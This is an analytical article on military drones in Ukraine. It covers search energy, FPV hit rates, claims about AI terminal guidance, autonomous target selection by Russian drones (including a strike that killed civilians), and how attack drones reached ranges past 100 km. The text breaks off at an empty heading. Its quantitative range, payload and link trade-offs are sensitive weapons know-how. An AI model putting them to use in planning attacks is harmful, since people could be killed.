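At about this speed, a Mavic 3 draws 107 watts, so 15 minutes of searching takes 27 watt-hours. A 15-watt computer running throughout would add just under 4 watt-hours. If it examined ten images a second, each would take 1.5 joules, compared with about 96,000 joules for the whole flight. Recognising the hiker in the image that shows them takes almost none of this energy, and most of it is used to fly the camera to where it can take that image.

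The drone would use about 50 watt-hours per square kilometre, so it could cover roughly 1.5 square kilometres on a full battery. Flying faster than its best speed for range would cover more ground per minute but less per battery.

| Search with 15 minutes of flight | Area covered at best |
|---|---|
| One drone, 50 m strip | 0.54 km² |
| Search area 3 km away, drone must return | 0.24 km² |
| Strips only 30 m apart, to allow for navigation errors | 0.32 km² |
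| Strip 100 m wide | 1.08 km² |
| Four drones, no overlap | 2.16 km² |

The second row subtracts 500 seconds for the journey out and back. The third allows for the drone straying up to 10 metres to either side of its planned track. Two neighbouring tracks could then end up 20 metres further apart than planned, so the planned spacing has to be narrower to leave no gap.

### Better recognition, better information and more drones

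Better recognition can greatly reduce the energy a search uses. If the software notices 60 per cent of the hikers who appear in its images, two passes over the right area will find the hiker 84 per cent of the time, assuming the two chances are independent. Software that notices 95 per cent finds the hiker more often in a single pass, with half the energy.

Software that can recognise a person from fewer pixels also lets the drone fly higher and search a wider strip. If it needs only half as many pixels across the person, the same camera can cover a strip twice as wide. Trees and buildings limit this gain because they hide people from the camera. False alarms also take up search time. If the drone spends 30 seconds checking each one, ten of them use a third of a 15-minute search.

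Knowing roughly where the hiker is usually makes a bigger difference, because the search area grows with the square of the uncertainty. If a phone signal places the hiker within 200 metres of a point, the drone can search the resulting 0.13 square kilometres in about three and a half minutes. If the uncertainty is 2 kilometres, the area is 100 times as large and the search takes nearly six hours, or 24 flights of 15 minutes. Better recognition alone would match that improvement only if the camera could cover a strip 5 kilometres wide.

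The drone's own navigation error adds to this uncertainty. If it has drifted by 200 metres, it may have to search that smaller circle even when the rescuers know exactly where the hiker is. The winning drone in the German competition also had to search, because the printed map gave each waypoint to within about 20 metres. When the drone did not see the flag at a waypoint, it flew a square search pattern. It found 11 of the 13 flags it looked for.

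Position information also goes out of date. After 15 minutes, a hiker walking at 1 metre per second could be anywhere within 900 metres of the last known position. That circle covers 2.5 square kilometres, nearly five times the area the drone could search in that time. The circle becomes larger than the searched area after a little over three minutes.

Several drones can cover the ground before the hiker moves far. Five drones searching separate strips could cover 2.7 square kilometres in 15 minutes, slightly more than the hiker's possible area at the end. Each drone uses its own battery, so the energy per square kilometre does not fall. The drones also need to divide the area between them. If their flights overlap at random, search theory gives the chance that at least one passes over a stationary hiker as

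chance = 1 − e^(−area flown ÷ area to search)

Flying enough to cover the whole area once would then find the hiker only 63 per cent of the time, even with perfect recognition.

Battery life limits how long a small armed drone can search for its own targets. TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* argues that cheap drones will soon choose their own targets in large numbers and calls this "not even a major challenge to accomplish". That may be right about recognizing targets, but its example of a drone thoroughly searching a large area is the Shahed-136, a long-range attack aircraft that burns fuel and can stay up for hours. A small battery-powered multirotor with the same software would have only minutes to search. Terminal guidance largely avoids the problem because a person has already found the target.

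## Drone sorties in Ukraine and the measured effect of AI guidance

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes how one Ukrainian drone team's flights ended. Jajcay, a former officer in the Slovak armed forces, served with the team as a volunteer for six months in 2024 and 2025, in one of the most heavily contested parts of the Donbas. The team flew single-use FPV drones, which pilots steered by radio from up to 10 kilometres away.

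### One team's record

In 43 per cent of sorties, the drone hit the intended target and its warhead exploded. Radio problems caused most of the failures. Russian jamming ended 31 per cent of sorties. About 3 per cent failed because Ukrainian units switched on their own jammers without warning the team, and at least 3 per cent failed because of interference from another drone. In about 10 per cent, the drone hit its target but the warhead did not explode.

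| Outcome | Per 100 sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit, and the warhead exploded | 43 |
| Lost to Russian jamming | 31 |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming | about 3 |
| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3 |
| Hit, but the warhead failed | about 10 |
| Everything else | about 10 |

Jajcay does not give the last figure. It is the remainder after subtracting the others, and it assumes that each failed sortie had a single cause. It includes sorties that failed because the pilot missed, the drone flew into trees or power lines, or the battery died in the air. Jajcay writes that batteries often died mid-flight, but by these figures, dead batteries ended at most about one sortie in ten. Limited energy probably mattered more before take-off, when it determined which targets the team could try to reach.

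The table leaves out the roughly one in four drones that could not take off because of a fault, usually in the radio receiver or video transmitter. Crews stripped many of these for spare parts. The team also refused missions it knew would fail because of weather, technical trouble or interference. If refused missions count as failures, the success rate drops to between 20 and 30 per cent. The team must therefore have refused between 43 and 115 missions for every 100 sorties it flew.

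One team's record is weak evidence about a whole front. Jajcay does not say how many sorties he counted, but chance alone could easily move the result by ten percentage points either way if there were 100, or by about five if there were 400. The circumstances of the flights probably matter more than chance. Commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where Russian jammers were almost certainly running, which raised the losses. But the vast majority of sorties were against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit, and a damaged vehicle is probably easier to hit than a moving one. Only a single-digit percentage of missions achieved a precise strike that no other weapon could have made.

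### Other hit rates

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers. Front-line operators told her that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50 per cent.

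By that standard, Jajcay's team was skilled if the operators counted only the flights they made. If they also counted cancelled missions, their figures should be compared with his 20 to 30 per cent, which would make the team only above average. Differences in counting could explain much of the spread between published figures.

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, uses 30 to 50 per cent as the general success rate for FPV drones without AI. That is about three times the rate the operators gave Bondar for most missions, so the estimated benefit of AI guidance depends heavily on which figure is used as the baseline.

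### Drones' share of casualties

Weapons that usually miss can still cause most of an army's casualties if the enemy uses enough of them. At the 2025 rate of about 200,000 FPV drones a month, a hit rate of 15 per cent would produce 30,000 hits a month.

A Ukrainian medical commander quoted in The Economist's *Engines of war* attributed more than half of injuries to drones, up from a quarter at the end of 2023. At one medical facility near Pokrovsk in 2025, FPV drones alone caused 70 per cent of injuries, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cites a European analysis that attributes 70 to 80 per cent of Russian dead and wounded in 2025 to drones. Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre estimates that drones cause about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties and that tactical drones account for 60 to 70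 per cent of the Russian equipment Ukraine has damaged or destroyed.

These figures cover different armies and kinds of drone. Only the one from Pokrovsk isolates FPV drones, and not everyone who dies at the front reaches a medical facility. Jajcay, although he had doubts about the weapon, thought an estimate of 60 to 70 per cent for all drones was probably about right. Any such count is difficult partly because, as his own record shows, an FPV drone may hit a position that a mortar has already hit, and somebody has to decide which of them caused the casualties.

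Hits are also a poor measure of harm. According to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026 and killed or wounded nearly 30,000 troops. If both numbers are right, at least 170,000 of those hits injured nobody.

### Guidance to a target that a person has chosen

Terminal guidance addresses Russian jamming, the largest single cause of failure in Jajcay's record, but few drones had the software while he was at the front. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a per cent of its total of nearly 2 million for the year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine aimed to raise that share to 50 per cent in 2025. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.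 DroneXL reported that by July 2026 Ukrainian factories were fitting tens of thousands of drones a month with modules from one company, The Fourth Law.

That company's TFL-1 is a small camera and computer for ordinary FPV drones. At a demonstration for Bondar, a moving truck appeared in the pilot's view, and a switch handed control to the software. One algorithm followed the truck while another flew the drone. The operator can mark a target up to 1,000 metres away. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in 50 seconds, so the software would control about a twentieth of a 15-minute flight. The battery also has to last while a person searches for the target.

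In September 2025, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, said the module had made drone strikes two to four times as effective for 10 per cent more cost (Litnarovych, *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*). He gave no baseline, and "effective" could mean hits per flight, hits per drone delivered or targets destroyed, which can differ a lot. DroneXL notes that the figures are a manufacturer's claims, not independent test data.

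CSIS's own, better-known estimate, from Bondar's report, is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Several people from different military organisations and companies told her these figures were correct, which is some support, although the companies sell the technology. The report does not compare guided and unguided drones in the same units over the same months. Units may well have saved their guided drones for better pilots or clearer targets, which would inflate the difference. The Economist and Breaking Defense repeated CSIS's estimate without adding evidence.

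The measured effect of AI guidance also depends on whether success means hitting a target or destroying it. Operators told Bondar that guidance brings a drone within a reasonable radius of its target. A tank will probably be hit, but not necessarily at a weak point, so the number of vehicles destroyed may have risen by less than the number of hits.

The Bumblebee is a quadcopter made by Perennial Autonomy, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded as Project Eagle. Janes, the defence publisher, has reported that tens of thousands of the first version are in Ukraine. The drone's software highlights soldiers, vehicles and bunkers in the image, sometimes before the pilot has noticed them. Once the pilot decides what to attack, the software handles the final approach.

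DroneXL (2026) reported that a sales pamphlet obtained by The New York Times claimed over 70 per cent direct hits. The newspaper's article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also cites a manufacturer's pamphlet for a total of more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. Pilots said they had flown thousands more since. If the hit rate covers all of the first 1,000 flights, chance would shift it by no more than about three percentage points. The larger uncertainties are which flights the company counted and what the same pilots would have achieved with ordinary drones.

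The **Hornet** is a winged attack drone from Swift Beat, another name Schmidt's venture has used. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, places it among the "middle strike" drones that have attacked Russian supply convoys since the spring of 2026. Software guides these drones to their targets when the operator loses contact. No hit rate for the Hornet appears to be public.

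### Drones that choose for themselves

The best evidence that weapons have selected their own targets in this war concerns two winged Russian drones. Neither has a published hit rate.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar 2026) describes the **V2U** as a probable case of a fully autonomous weapon in combat. V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, through which an operator could have taken part. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of contacting an operator, but did have an Nvidia computer powerful enough for image recognition. Bondar mentions preplanned routes, so people evidently plan the mission, while the software searches for a target and selects it.

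The missing modem is good evidence that nobody was steering, but weaker evidence about target selection, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a link. Bondar bases the claim about target selection on the computer, an analysis of the software and accounts of how the drones behaved. In one account, from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But this was before the versions without modems were found, and if those seven drones had modems like the ones recovered in June, an operator may have been involved in the attack.

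Claims about V2U swarms need similar care. Bondar suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but states that this is an inference. She describes groups of six or seven, while Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, which cites her report, puts the number in the dozens.

The Molniya is a cheap drone that Russia builds in large numbers. As Bondar described it in April 2026, an operator locks the drone on to a target, and simple software follows a moving, high-contrast shape without recognising what it is. In May, Russia began testing a version that picks its own targets, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times.

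On 6 July 2026 one of these drones killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station, and on the way in the software selected the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed its target because it failed to get round an apartment building. It hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering there.

This account comes only from the Ukrainian side, from air defence commanders and the team that examined the wreckage. However, their evidence went beyond a missing antenna. The drone's computer was not encrypted, and officials said they could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified which objects to attack. The evidence that the drone selected its own targets is therefore stronger than it is for the V2U.

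People chose the petrol station and the drone's software then selected an object there to attack, so how autonomous the drone was depends on whether the station or the object counts as the target. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool that its developers had trained in simulation to look for particular objects. The drone did not have to search the city for a target, which would have taken far more flying time.

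| Drone | What a person decides | What the software does | Published figure | Who supplied it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV with TFL-1 | the target | steers to it from up to 1,000 m | 2 to 4 times as effective | the maker | none given |
| Bumblebee | the target | highlights possible targets, flies the final approach | over 70% direct hits | the maker | none given |
| Hornet | probably the target | steers to it if the link fails | none known | – | – |
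| V2U, late 2025 | the planned mission | searches, selects and attacks | none known | – | – |
| Molniya, July 2026 | the place | selects an object there and attacks | none known | – | – |

AI target selection was still far from replacing pilots in autumn 2026. In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded that AI helps drones under jamming but cannot yet fully take over from the operator. A month later, Kakissis's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

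### Checking the multiples

Jajcay's figures make it possible to test how much guidance could have helped a real team. Suppose it had rescued every sortie that his team lost to jamming or interference, 37 in every 100. Of the other 63, 43 succeeded, or 68 per cent. If the rescued sorties had done equally well, the total would have been

43 + 37 × (43 ÷ 63) ≈ 68 hits per 100 sorties

That is 1.6 times the original 43. If every rescued sortie had hit, the total would have been 80, or 1.9 times.

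The same reasoning gives a general rule. If radio problems end a share *j* of sorties, and guidance rescues all of them without changing anything else, then

multiple = 1 ÷ (1 − *j*)

If *j*, the share of sorties ended by radio problems, is 0.37, the number of hits is multiplied by 1.6. The share would have to be one half for hits to double and three quarters for them to quadruple.

A team that starts from a low hit rate has more room to improve. A team that starts at 43 per cent can improve by a factor of at most 2.3, at which point every sortie hits. A fourfold gain requires a starting rate of 25 per cent or below. Such low rates are plausible for new pilots and under heavy jamming. New pilots also benefit because the software takes over the difficult last seconds of steering. The gain from easier steering was small for Jajcay's team. Even if guidance had also prevented every failure in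 the "everything else" row, the total would have been 90, a 2.1-fold gain.

The multiple could also be larger if guidance let teams fly missions they would otherwise cancel. At 25 per cent, the middle of Jajcay's range, his team turned down 72 requests for every 100 sorties it flew. He does not say how many of those refusals were due to interference. If interference caused a third of them, and guidance had let the team fly those missions, hits would have roughly doubled, from 43 to about 85. If it caused all of them, hits would have risen to about 117, or 2.7 times as many. The team would also have used more drones, so this is a gain in missions completed, not in hits per drone.

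| Estimate | Hit rate without guidance | Hit rate with guidance | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10 to 20% | 70 to 80% | 3.5 to 8 |
| Kirichenko | 30 to 50% | about 80% | 1.6 to 2.7 |
| Jajcay's team, calculated | 43% | 68%, at most 80% | 1.6, at most 1.9 |
| Maker of TFL-1 | not given | not given | 2 to 4 |
| Maker of Bumblebee | not given | over 70% | not given |

CSIS summarises its figures as a three- to fourfold improvement, but this is correct only when measured from the upper end of its baseline. From a baseline of 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

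The estimates put the success rate of guided drones between about 68 and 80 per cent, but differ by a factor of up to five for unguided ones. A large multiple may therefore reflect pilots' poor results before guidance more than the quality of the software. For Azhnyuk's claim, a doubling is easy to believe for an average unit. A fourfold increase is believable for a poor or heavily jammed unit, but not for a team like Jajcay's.

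In this calculation, any reliable link, including a fibre-optic cable, would save the same sorties as AI guidance. Jajcay had not used fibre-optic drones himself, but he noted that the cable can snag and restricts how the drone manoeuvres. Bondar points out that the cable's weight also reduces payload and endurance, whereas the Molniya's image software preserves both.

### What guidance leaves in place

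AI guidance reduces the number of batteries needed for each hit, although each battery still gives the same few minutes of flight. At a hit rate of 43 per cent, a team uses 2.3 drones per hit on average, and at 68 per cent it uses about 1.5.

Guidance also does nothing for drones that fail before take-off or after impact. Of every 100 drones delivered to a team like Jajcay's, about 75 could fly. At his hit rate they would score 32 hits, and with perfect protection from radio problems 51. Without AI, but with every drone able to take off and every warhead working, the team would score 53. Ordinary quality control could have added about as many hits as perfect protection from radio problems, although this slightly overstates its benefit because crews could repair some of the faulty drones in the field. With both improvements, the team would have scored about 84.

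Weather still stops flights. Jajcay found that wind, rain, snow and fog each kept drones on the ground, and in May 2026 Small Wars Journal listed dust, icing, fog and cold as weaknesses of common FPV quadcopters. Image software may add to the difficulty because it needs a clear view. According to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report from late 2025, developers warn that their software works differently depending on weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference.

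Darkness also limits drone use. Few of the drones Jajcay saw had night vision, and those that did cost twice as much as the basic model. In a Ukrainian winter it is dark for 14 hours a day, so a drone without night vision is useless more than half the time, whatever its hit rate in daylight.

AI guidance has made training easier, though it is hard to say by how much. The standard Ukrainian course for FPV pilots lasted about five weeks in Jajcay's time, and he thought its graduates still needed practice at the front. Bondar heard that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. But someone still has to fly the drone to within sight of the target and find it. More than a year after Bondar's report appeared, Small Wars Journal still described FPV drones as needing skilled people.

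The software can also fail in its own ways. The calculation assumes that the software never loses a target or hits the wrong one. The Zaporizhzhia drone did not get past a building that a competent pilot with a working link would probably have flown around.

### Jajcay's doubts and the evidence of 2026

Jajcay advised NATO armies against buying FPV drones because the drones were unreliable and his team mostly used them for jobs a mortar could have done faster and for less than a fifth of the cost. A good mortar crew could hit a target within five minutes, even in the dark and in bad weather, while his team needed about 15 minutes in the best conditions.

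Axe responds that Jajcay was right at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. The wide use of guided drones in 2026 and the run of successful attacks on convoys are good evidence that guidance works under jamming. They do not show what share of flights succeed, because strike videos do not show the drones that crashed on the way. Jajcay expected better radios, production and training to fix some of the faults he described. His reliability figures now apply to an older generation of drones, except for those on weather, darkness and manufacturing.

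Jajcay's comparison with mortars is harder to answer with hit rates. In *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, an analyst attributes Ukraine's improved performance partly to better use of drones, but much more to combining them with infantry, artillery and other tools. This fits what Jajcay saw, which was drones finishing off what other weapons had begun. The analyst's account does not support replacing artillery with drones, which Jajcay also opposed.

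Distance weakens his case more than accuracy does. He could not remember his team ever striking a target beyond mortar range. According to The Gaze, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said he hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and could not have done so without AI guidance. The winged drones that Axe describes operate across a supply zone about 240 kilometres deep, beyond mortar range. Software helps these drones hit a target when the link fails, but they need wings and enough stored energy to reach it.

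## How attack drones came to fly 100 kilometres

In 2024 and 2025, Jajcay's team flew its FPV drones to targets up to 10 kilometres away. In July 2026 the head of a Ukrainian guidance company announced that an FPV drone had flown 110 kilometres. Batteries improve by only a few per cent a year, so better batteries cannot explain most of the increase.

### Records and ordinary flights

FPV drones reached 3 to 5 kilometres early in the war, according to DroneXL. Battery energy was probably not the main obstacle. BlueBird Tech, a Ukrainian manufacturer, lists a current radio-controlled model that flies for 15 minutes and cruises at 70 kilometres an hour, enough to cover about 17 kilometres. Even a drone with a third of that endurance could have flown 5 kilometres. Better radio links, relay drones and larger batteries raised the usual range to between 10 and 20 kilometres, and in October 2023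 a Ukrainian pilot hit a Russian tank at a range of 22 kilometres, a record at the time.

The next three record claims came close together. On 26 May 2026 Serhii Sternenko, a fundraiser who advises Ukraine's defence minister, published messages from drone operators who said they had hit a vehicle at 102 kilometres. Euromaidan Press could not verify the claim (*Ukrainian operators say their FPV hit Russian truck at record 102 km*, 2026). Within a day, a border guard unit called Phoenix reported a strike at 103 kilometres. A claim of 110 kilometres came from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the TFL-1 guidance module that the drone carried. No independent confirmation of any of the three claims appears to be public.

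| When | Distance | Kind of figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the war | 3 to 5 km | usual reach | DroneXL |
| October 2023 | 22 km | record | DroneXL |
| May 2026 | 102 km | record, unconfirmed | the operators, through Sternenko |
| May 2026 | 103 km | record, unconfirmed | the Phoenix unit |
| June 2026 | 25 to 30 km | usual reach | Kryzhanivska |
| July 2026 | 110 km | record, unconfirmed | the guidance module's maker |

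It is also unclear what the distances measure. DroneXL counts the 102 kilometres from the front line, which would mean the drone flew further, since its crew would have launched it from behind the line. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, treats the 103 kilometres as the distance flown. Defence24's *FPV quadcopter hits target 103 km away* repeats a claim that the drone flew without a relay, but the unit told Kryzhanivska that such flights depend partly on a second operator who handles signal relay.

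Ordinary flights are much shorter. Kryzhanivska puts the usual reach of multirotor FPV drones at 25 to 30 kilometres, and a contact in the armed forces told her that better batteries let his unit reach 50. Sternenko describes flights of 50 to 70 kilometres as routine, and Phoenix describes 70 to 80 as routine. Sternenko raises money for long-range drones and Phoenix holds one of the records, so their figures are not a good guide to what the average unit achieves.

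Long-range strikes are also still rare compared with the number of drones Ukraine uses. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that analysts counted 130 intermediate-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. That count includes strikes by more expensive winged drones and misses strikes that left no public evidence. By comparison, Ukraine was using about 200,000 FPV drones a month a year earlier. Although the strikes are few, RSIS credits the campaign with tilting the war in Ukraine's favour.

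### Testing the 110-kilometre claim

Azhnyuk listed three changes to the drone, a quadcopter made by the Ukrainian firm Vyriy: a 40 amp-hour battery, the guidance module, and an 800-gram warhead instead of the usual 5-kilogram one. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $500 Vyriy FPV drone just flew 110 km* argues that these changes were probably not enough and that the drone must also have had a wing, which Azhnyuk did not list.

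The range formula supports the suspicion. Suppose that batteries made up half of the drone's mass, a very generous share, and stored 220 watt-hours per kilogram, about the same as a good pack of cylindrical cells. With the Mavic 3's *k* of about 1.1, the drone could fly

0.367 × 220 × 0.5 × 1.1 ≈ 44 km

The drone would need a *k* of about 2.7 to fly 110 kilometres. That is more than twice the usual value for a multirotor but about half that of a small winged aircraft, so a quadcopter with an added wing could plausibly reach it.

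The wing carries most of the weight during the cruise, and the drone then drops it so that it can manoeuvre like an ordinary quadcopter at the end. Peter Ryseck, who developed a small winged quadcopter at the University of Maryland, puts the gain in endurance at 30 to 50 per cent, while Russian sources claim that a ring-shaped wing triples an FPV drone's range, to about 50 kilometres. DroneXL reports both figures and attributes the May records to detachable wings. Circumstantial evidence supports this for the 103-kilometre flight. Phoenix told Kryzhanivska that its drone came from Sternenko's foundation, which had been raising money for winged drones since April. But Phoenix called the drone a standard one.

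A better battery could also explain part of the distance. Maksym Hnatyk of Pawell Power, a Ukrainian battery maker, told Euromaidan Press that batteries with 400 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram were already on the market and that semi-solid-state batteries, which replace much of the liquid inside the cell with a gel or solid, store 30 per cent more than lithium-ion ones of the same weight. Hnatyk has a commercial interest in these claims, and a 30 per cent gain on 220 watt-hours per kilogram gives only 286, well short of 400. Pawell's own flight record fits the smaller gain better. *200 kilometres into enemy rear areas* reports that in October 2025 a larger drone with a 15-kilogram warhead flew 197 kilometres on a Pawell battery, about 35 per cent further than its standard battery allowed.

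### A quadcopter without a wing

In November 2026 the Ukrainian company Warbirds showed a quadcopter that it claims can fly 100 kilometres, and it says one unit has a confirmed range of 110. InternetUA's *Українська Warbirds показала далекобійний FPV-дрон зі Starlink* (2026) does not mention a wing. If the claim is right, the formula's usual *k* is too low for this drone.

The quadcopter weighs 11.5 kilograms without a warhead. Its two batteries together should store about 2,300 watt-hours, assuming the usual voltage for packs of their type. At 220 watt-hours per kilogram, they would weigh more than 10 kilograms and leave only about 1 kilogram for the rest of the aircraft, so they must store much more energy per kilogram than that. If they make up half of the total mass with a 2-kilogram warhead, they store about 340 watt-hours per kilogram. If the published capacity is right, this is good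 evidence that high-energy packs have reached Ukrainian drones.

Flying 100 kilometres with the 2-kilogram warhead would require a *k* of about 1.6, and 110 kilometres about 1.8, which are high values for a multirotor. In the company's other test, the drone carried a 6-kilogram load for 33 to 35 minutes in field conditions. At its stated cruising speed of 90 to 100 kilometres an hour, it would have covered 50 to 58 kilometres, which gives a more ordinary *k* of about 1.0 to 1.2. With the same *k* and the lighter warhead, the drone would fly 64 to 76 kilometres.

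Wind might account for some of the remaining distance. A tailwind of 5 metres per second adds about a fifth to the range of a drone cruising at 90 kilometres an hour, and a crew trying for a record can wait for a day with a tailwind.

The table combines the two improvements, again with half of the drone's mass in batteries. It assumes that the wing raises range by 50 per cent, the upper end of Ryseck's estimate for endurance, and leaves out the wing's weight.

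| Aircraft | Battery | *k* | Range in still air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare quadcopter | 220 Wh/kg | 1.1 | 44 km |
| Bare quadcopter | 340 Wh/kg | 1.1 | 69 km |
| Quadcopter with wing | 220 Wh/kg | 1.65 | 67 km |
| Quadcopter with wing | 340 Wh/kg | 1.65 | 103 km |

Either improvement alone lets the drone fly the distances Sternenko calls routine, and both together bring it close to the records. The records are therefore physically plausible, but probably not for a bare quadcopter on an ordinary battery in still air.

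### What the extra distance costs

On the July flight, the drone offset most of its battery's weight by carrying a smaller warhead. Azhnyuk did not give the voltage of the 40 amp-hour pack, but at the voltages common in drones of this size, it would store roughly 900 to 1,200 watt-hours and weigh between 4 and 5.5 kilograms, assuming 220 watt-hours per kilogram. The smaller warhead, less than a sixth of the usual load, saved 4.2 kilograms. Euromaidan Press expects drones with this sort of reach to be used against lightly armoured vehicles.

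This makes the usual comparison between ranges misleading. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a sixfold increase, which is correct relative to a basic FPV drone with a range of about 19 kilometres. But Vyriy's largest model can carry up to 8 kilograms over 30 kilometres, and up to 50 in favourable conditions, according to Militarnyi's *VYRIY Develops MAX 15 FPV Drone to Strike Russian Fortifications*. The record distance is two to four times that model's range, with a tenth of its maximum load.

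The $500 price is also doubtful. The battery alone would cost $800 to $1,100 at the hobby-shop price of $0.90 per watt-hour, and the cells would cost more than €200 even at the bulk price of a good cylindrical type. The figure probably leaves out the battery, and perhaps the guidance module too. Roy Gardiner, an analyst whose group has built its own version, estimated that the wing would add only about $25 per drone in large numbers. Sternenko's campaign raised about $2.3 million for 3,600 upgraded drones, or about $640 each. Both prices are far below the $5,000 or more that DroneXL gives for a Hornet, but a drone with an 800-gram warhead cannot do everything a larger winged drone can.

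Longer flights also give jammers and interceptor drones more time to stop a drone. At 85 kilometres an hour, flying 110 kilometres takes about 78 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the 10 kilometres that Jajcay's team covered. DroneXL calls survival the open question about winged FPV drones. Nobody appears to have published the share that arrive, and a record flight doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed.

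The slow flight lets builders use high-energy cells that would fail in a 15-minute flight, because a pack that lasts 78 minutes discharges at an average of less than 1C. The cells must still supply short bursts of higher power for take-off and the final manoeuvres.

### Relays, cables and satellites

A drone with enough energy to fly 100 kilometres is of little use to a pilot who loses contact after 20. Radio at the frequencies FPV drones use travels in nearly straight lines, and the curve of the Earth gets in the way. For an antenna at ground level in flat country, the distance to the radio horizon is roughly

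distance (km) ≈ 4.1 × √height of the drone (m)

A drone 30 kilometres away must fly more than 50 metres up to stay in radio line of sight, and one 100 kilometres away must fly almost 600 metres up. A drone loses contact when it descends below that height, which is why Misha Rudominski, whose company makes military radios and signal repeaters, told Euromaidan Press that the 102-kilometre flight would need guidance software for the last stretch.

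An airborne relay extends the radio horizon without adding weight to the attack drone. However, it requires a second aircraft with its own battery and operator, which must stay up for most of the attack drone's flight. A camera quadcopter that hovers for 45 minutes could not cover a 73-minute flight to 103 kilometres on one battery. Chains of relays can reach further. Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026) reports that Russia has extended drone control to 175 kilometres with mesh networks, in which many radios pass a signal from one to the next. Most small quadcopters would run out of energy long before they flew that far.

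Fibre-optic cable prevents jamming altogether, but the drone has to carry it. The seller Flash Army lists reels of 1.81 kilograms for 20 kilometres, 2.15 for 25 and 2.55 for 30, so each extra kilometre adds 70 to 80 grams. The drone uses less energy to carry the cable as it unspools, but it must take off with the full weight. At the same rate, a 100-kilometre reel would weigh 7 or 8 kilograms, about as much as Vyriy's largest model can lift.

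BlueBird Tech sells the same 15-inch drone with either kind of link, which makes the cost easy to see.

| BlueBird Tech's Zhakh 15 | Radio | Fibre-optic cable |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | 5.2 kg | 2.8 kg |
| Operating radius | 20 km | 15 km |
| Cruising speed | 70 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Flight time | 15 min | 25 min |
| Battery cells | 24 | 32 |

The cable version carries a third more battery cells, yet it lifts 2.4 kilograms less and has a shorter range. Its flight time and cruising speed would allow 25 kilometres, so the cable's length, rather than the battery, limits its range. Stellarion's newest fibre-optic drone goes further, carrying 3 kilograms over 30 kilometres, and versions for 35 and 40 kilometres await official approval, according to InternetUA's *Виробник дронів розповів про новий FPV на оптоволокні* (2026). Litnarovych's *Ukrainian FPV Drone Sets Record With 42-Kilometer Strike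 on Russian Tank, Video* describes a fibre-optic strike at 42 kilometres, which a Ukrainian brigade reported in May 2025. A Ukrainian specialist cited by the Institute for the Study of War assessed that adding cable to Russia's winged Molniya drone would cut both its range and the size of its warhead.

Many units accept the shorter reach of fibre-optic drones. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that they made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The National Guard evidently valued a link that Russia cannot jam more than it valued distance.

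Satellite links work at any range because the signal goes up rather than along the ground. Warbirds' quadcopter uses Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and carries a separate power supply for the terminal. Each kilogram of such equipment added to a 13.5-kilogram drone cuts its range by about 7 per cent. *Ptashka Drones Unveiled Ptashka-17 Starlink FPV Drone with Satellite Control* (Safronov, 2026) describes another Ukrainian quadcopter, with a range of 70 kilometres and a payload of only 1.5 kilograms.

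The link also depends on a foreign company, so a drone with a full battery and clear weather may still be unable to fly its mission. Ptashka's figures assume that the drone uses the software of Starshield, SpaceX's military service. In November 2026 new speed restrictions on Starshield took effect across Ukrainian-controlled territory and along the front. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that after three days all missions using the service had failed. SpaceX and the Pentagon had given no explanation.

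### Carrier drones

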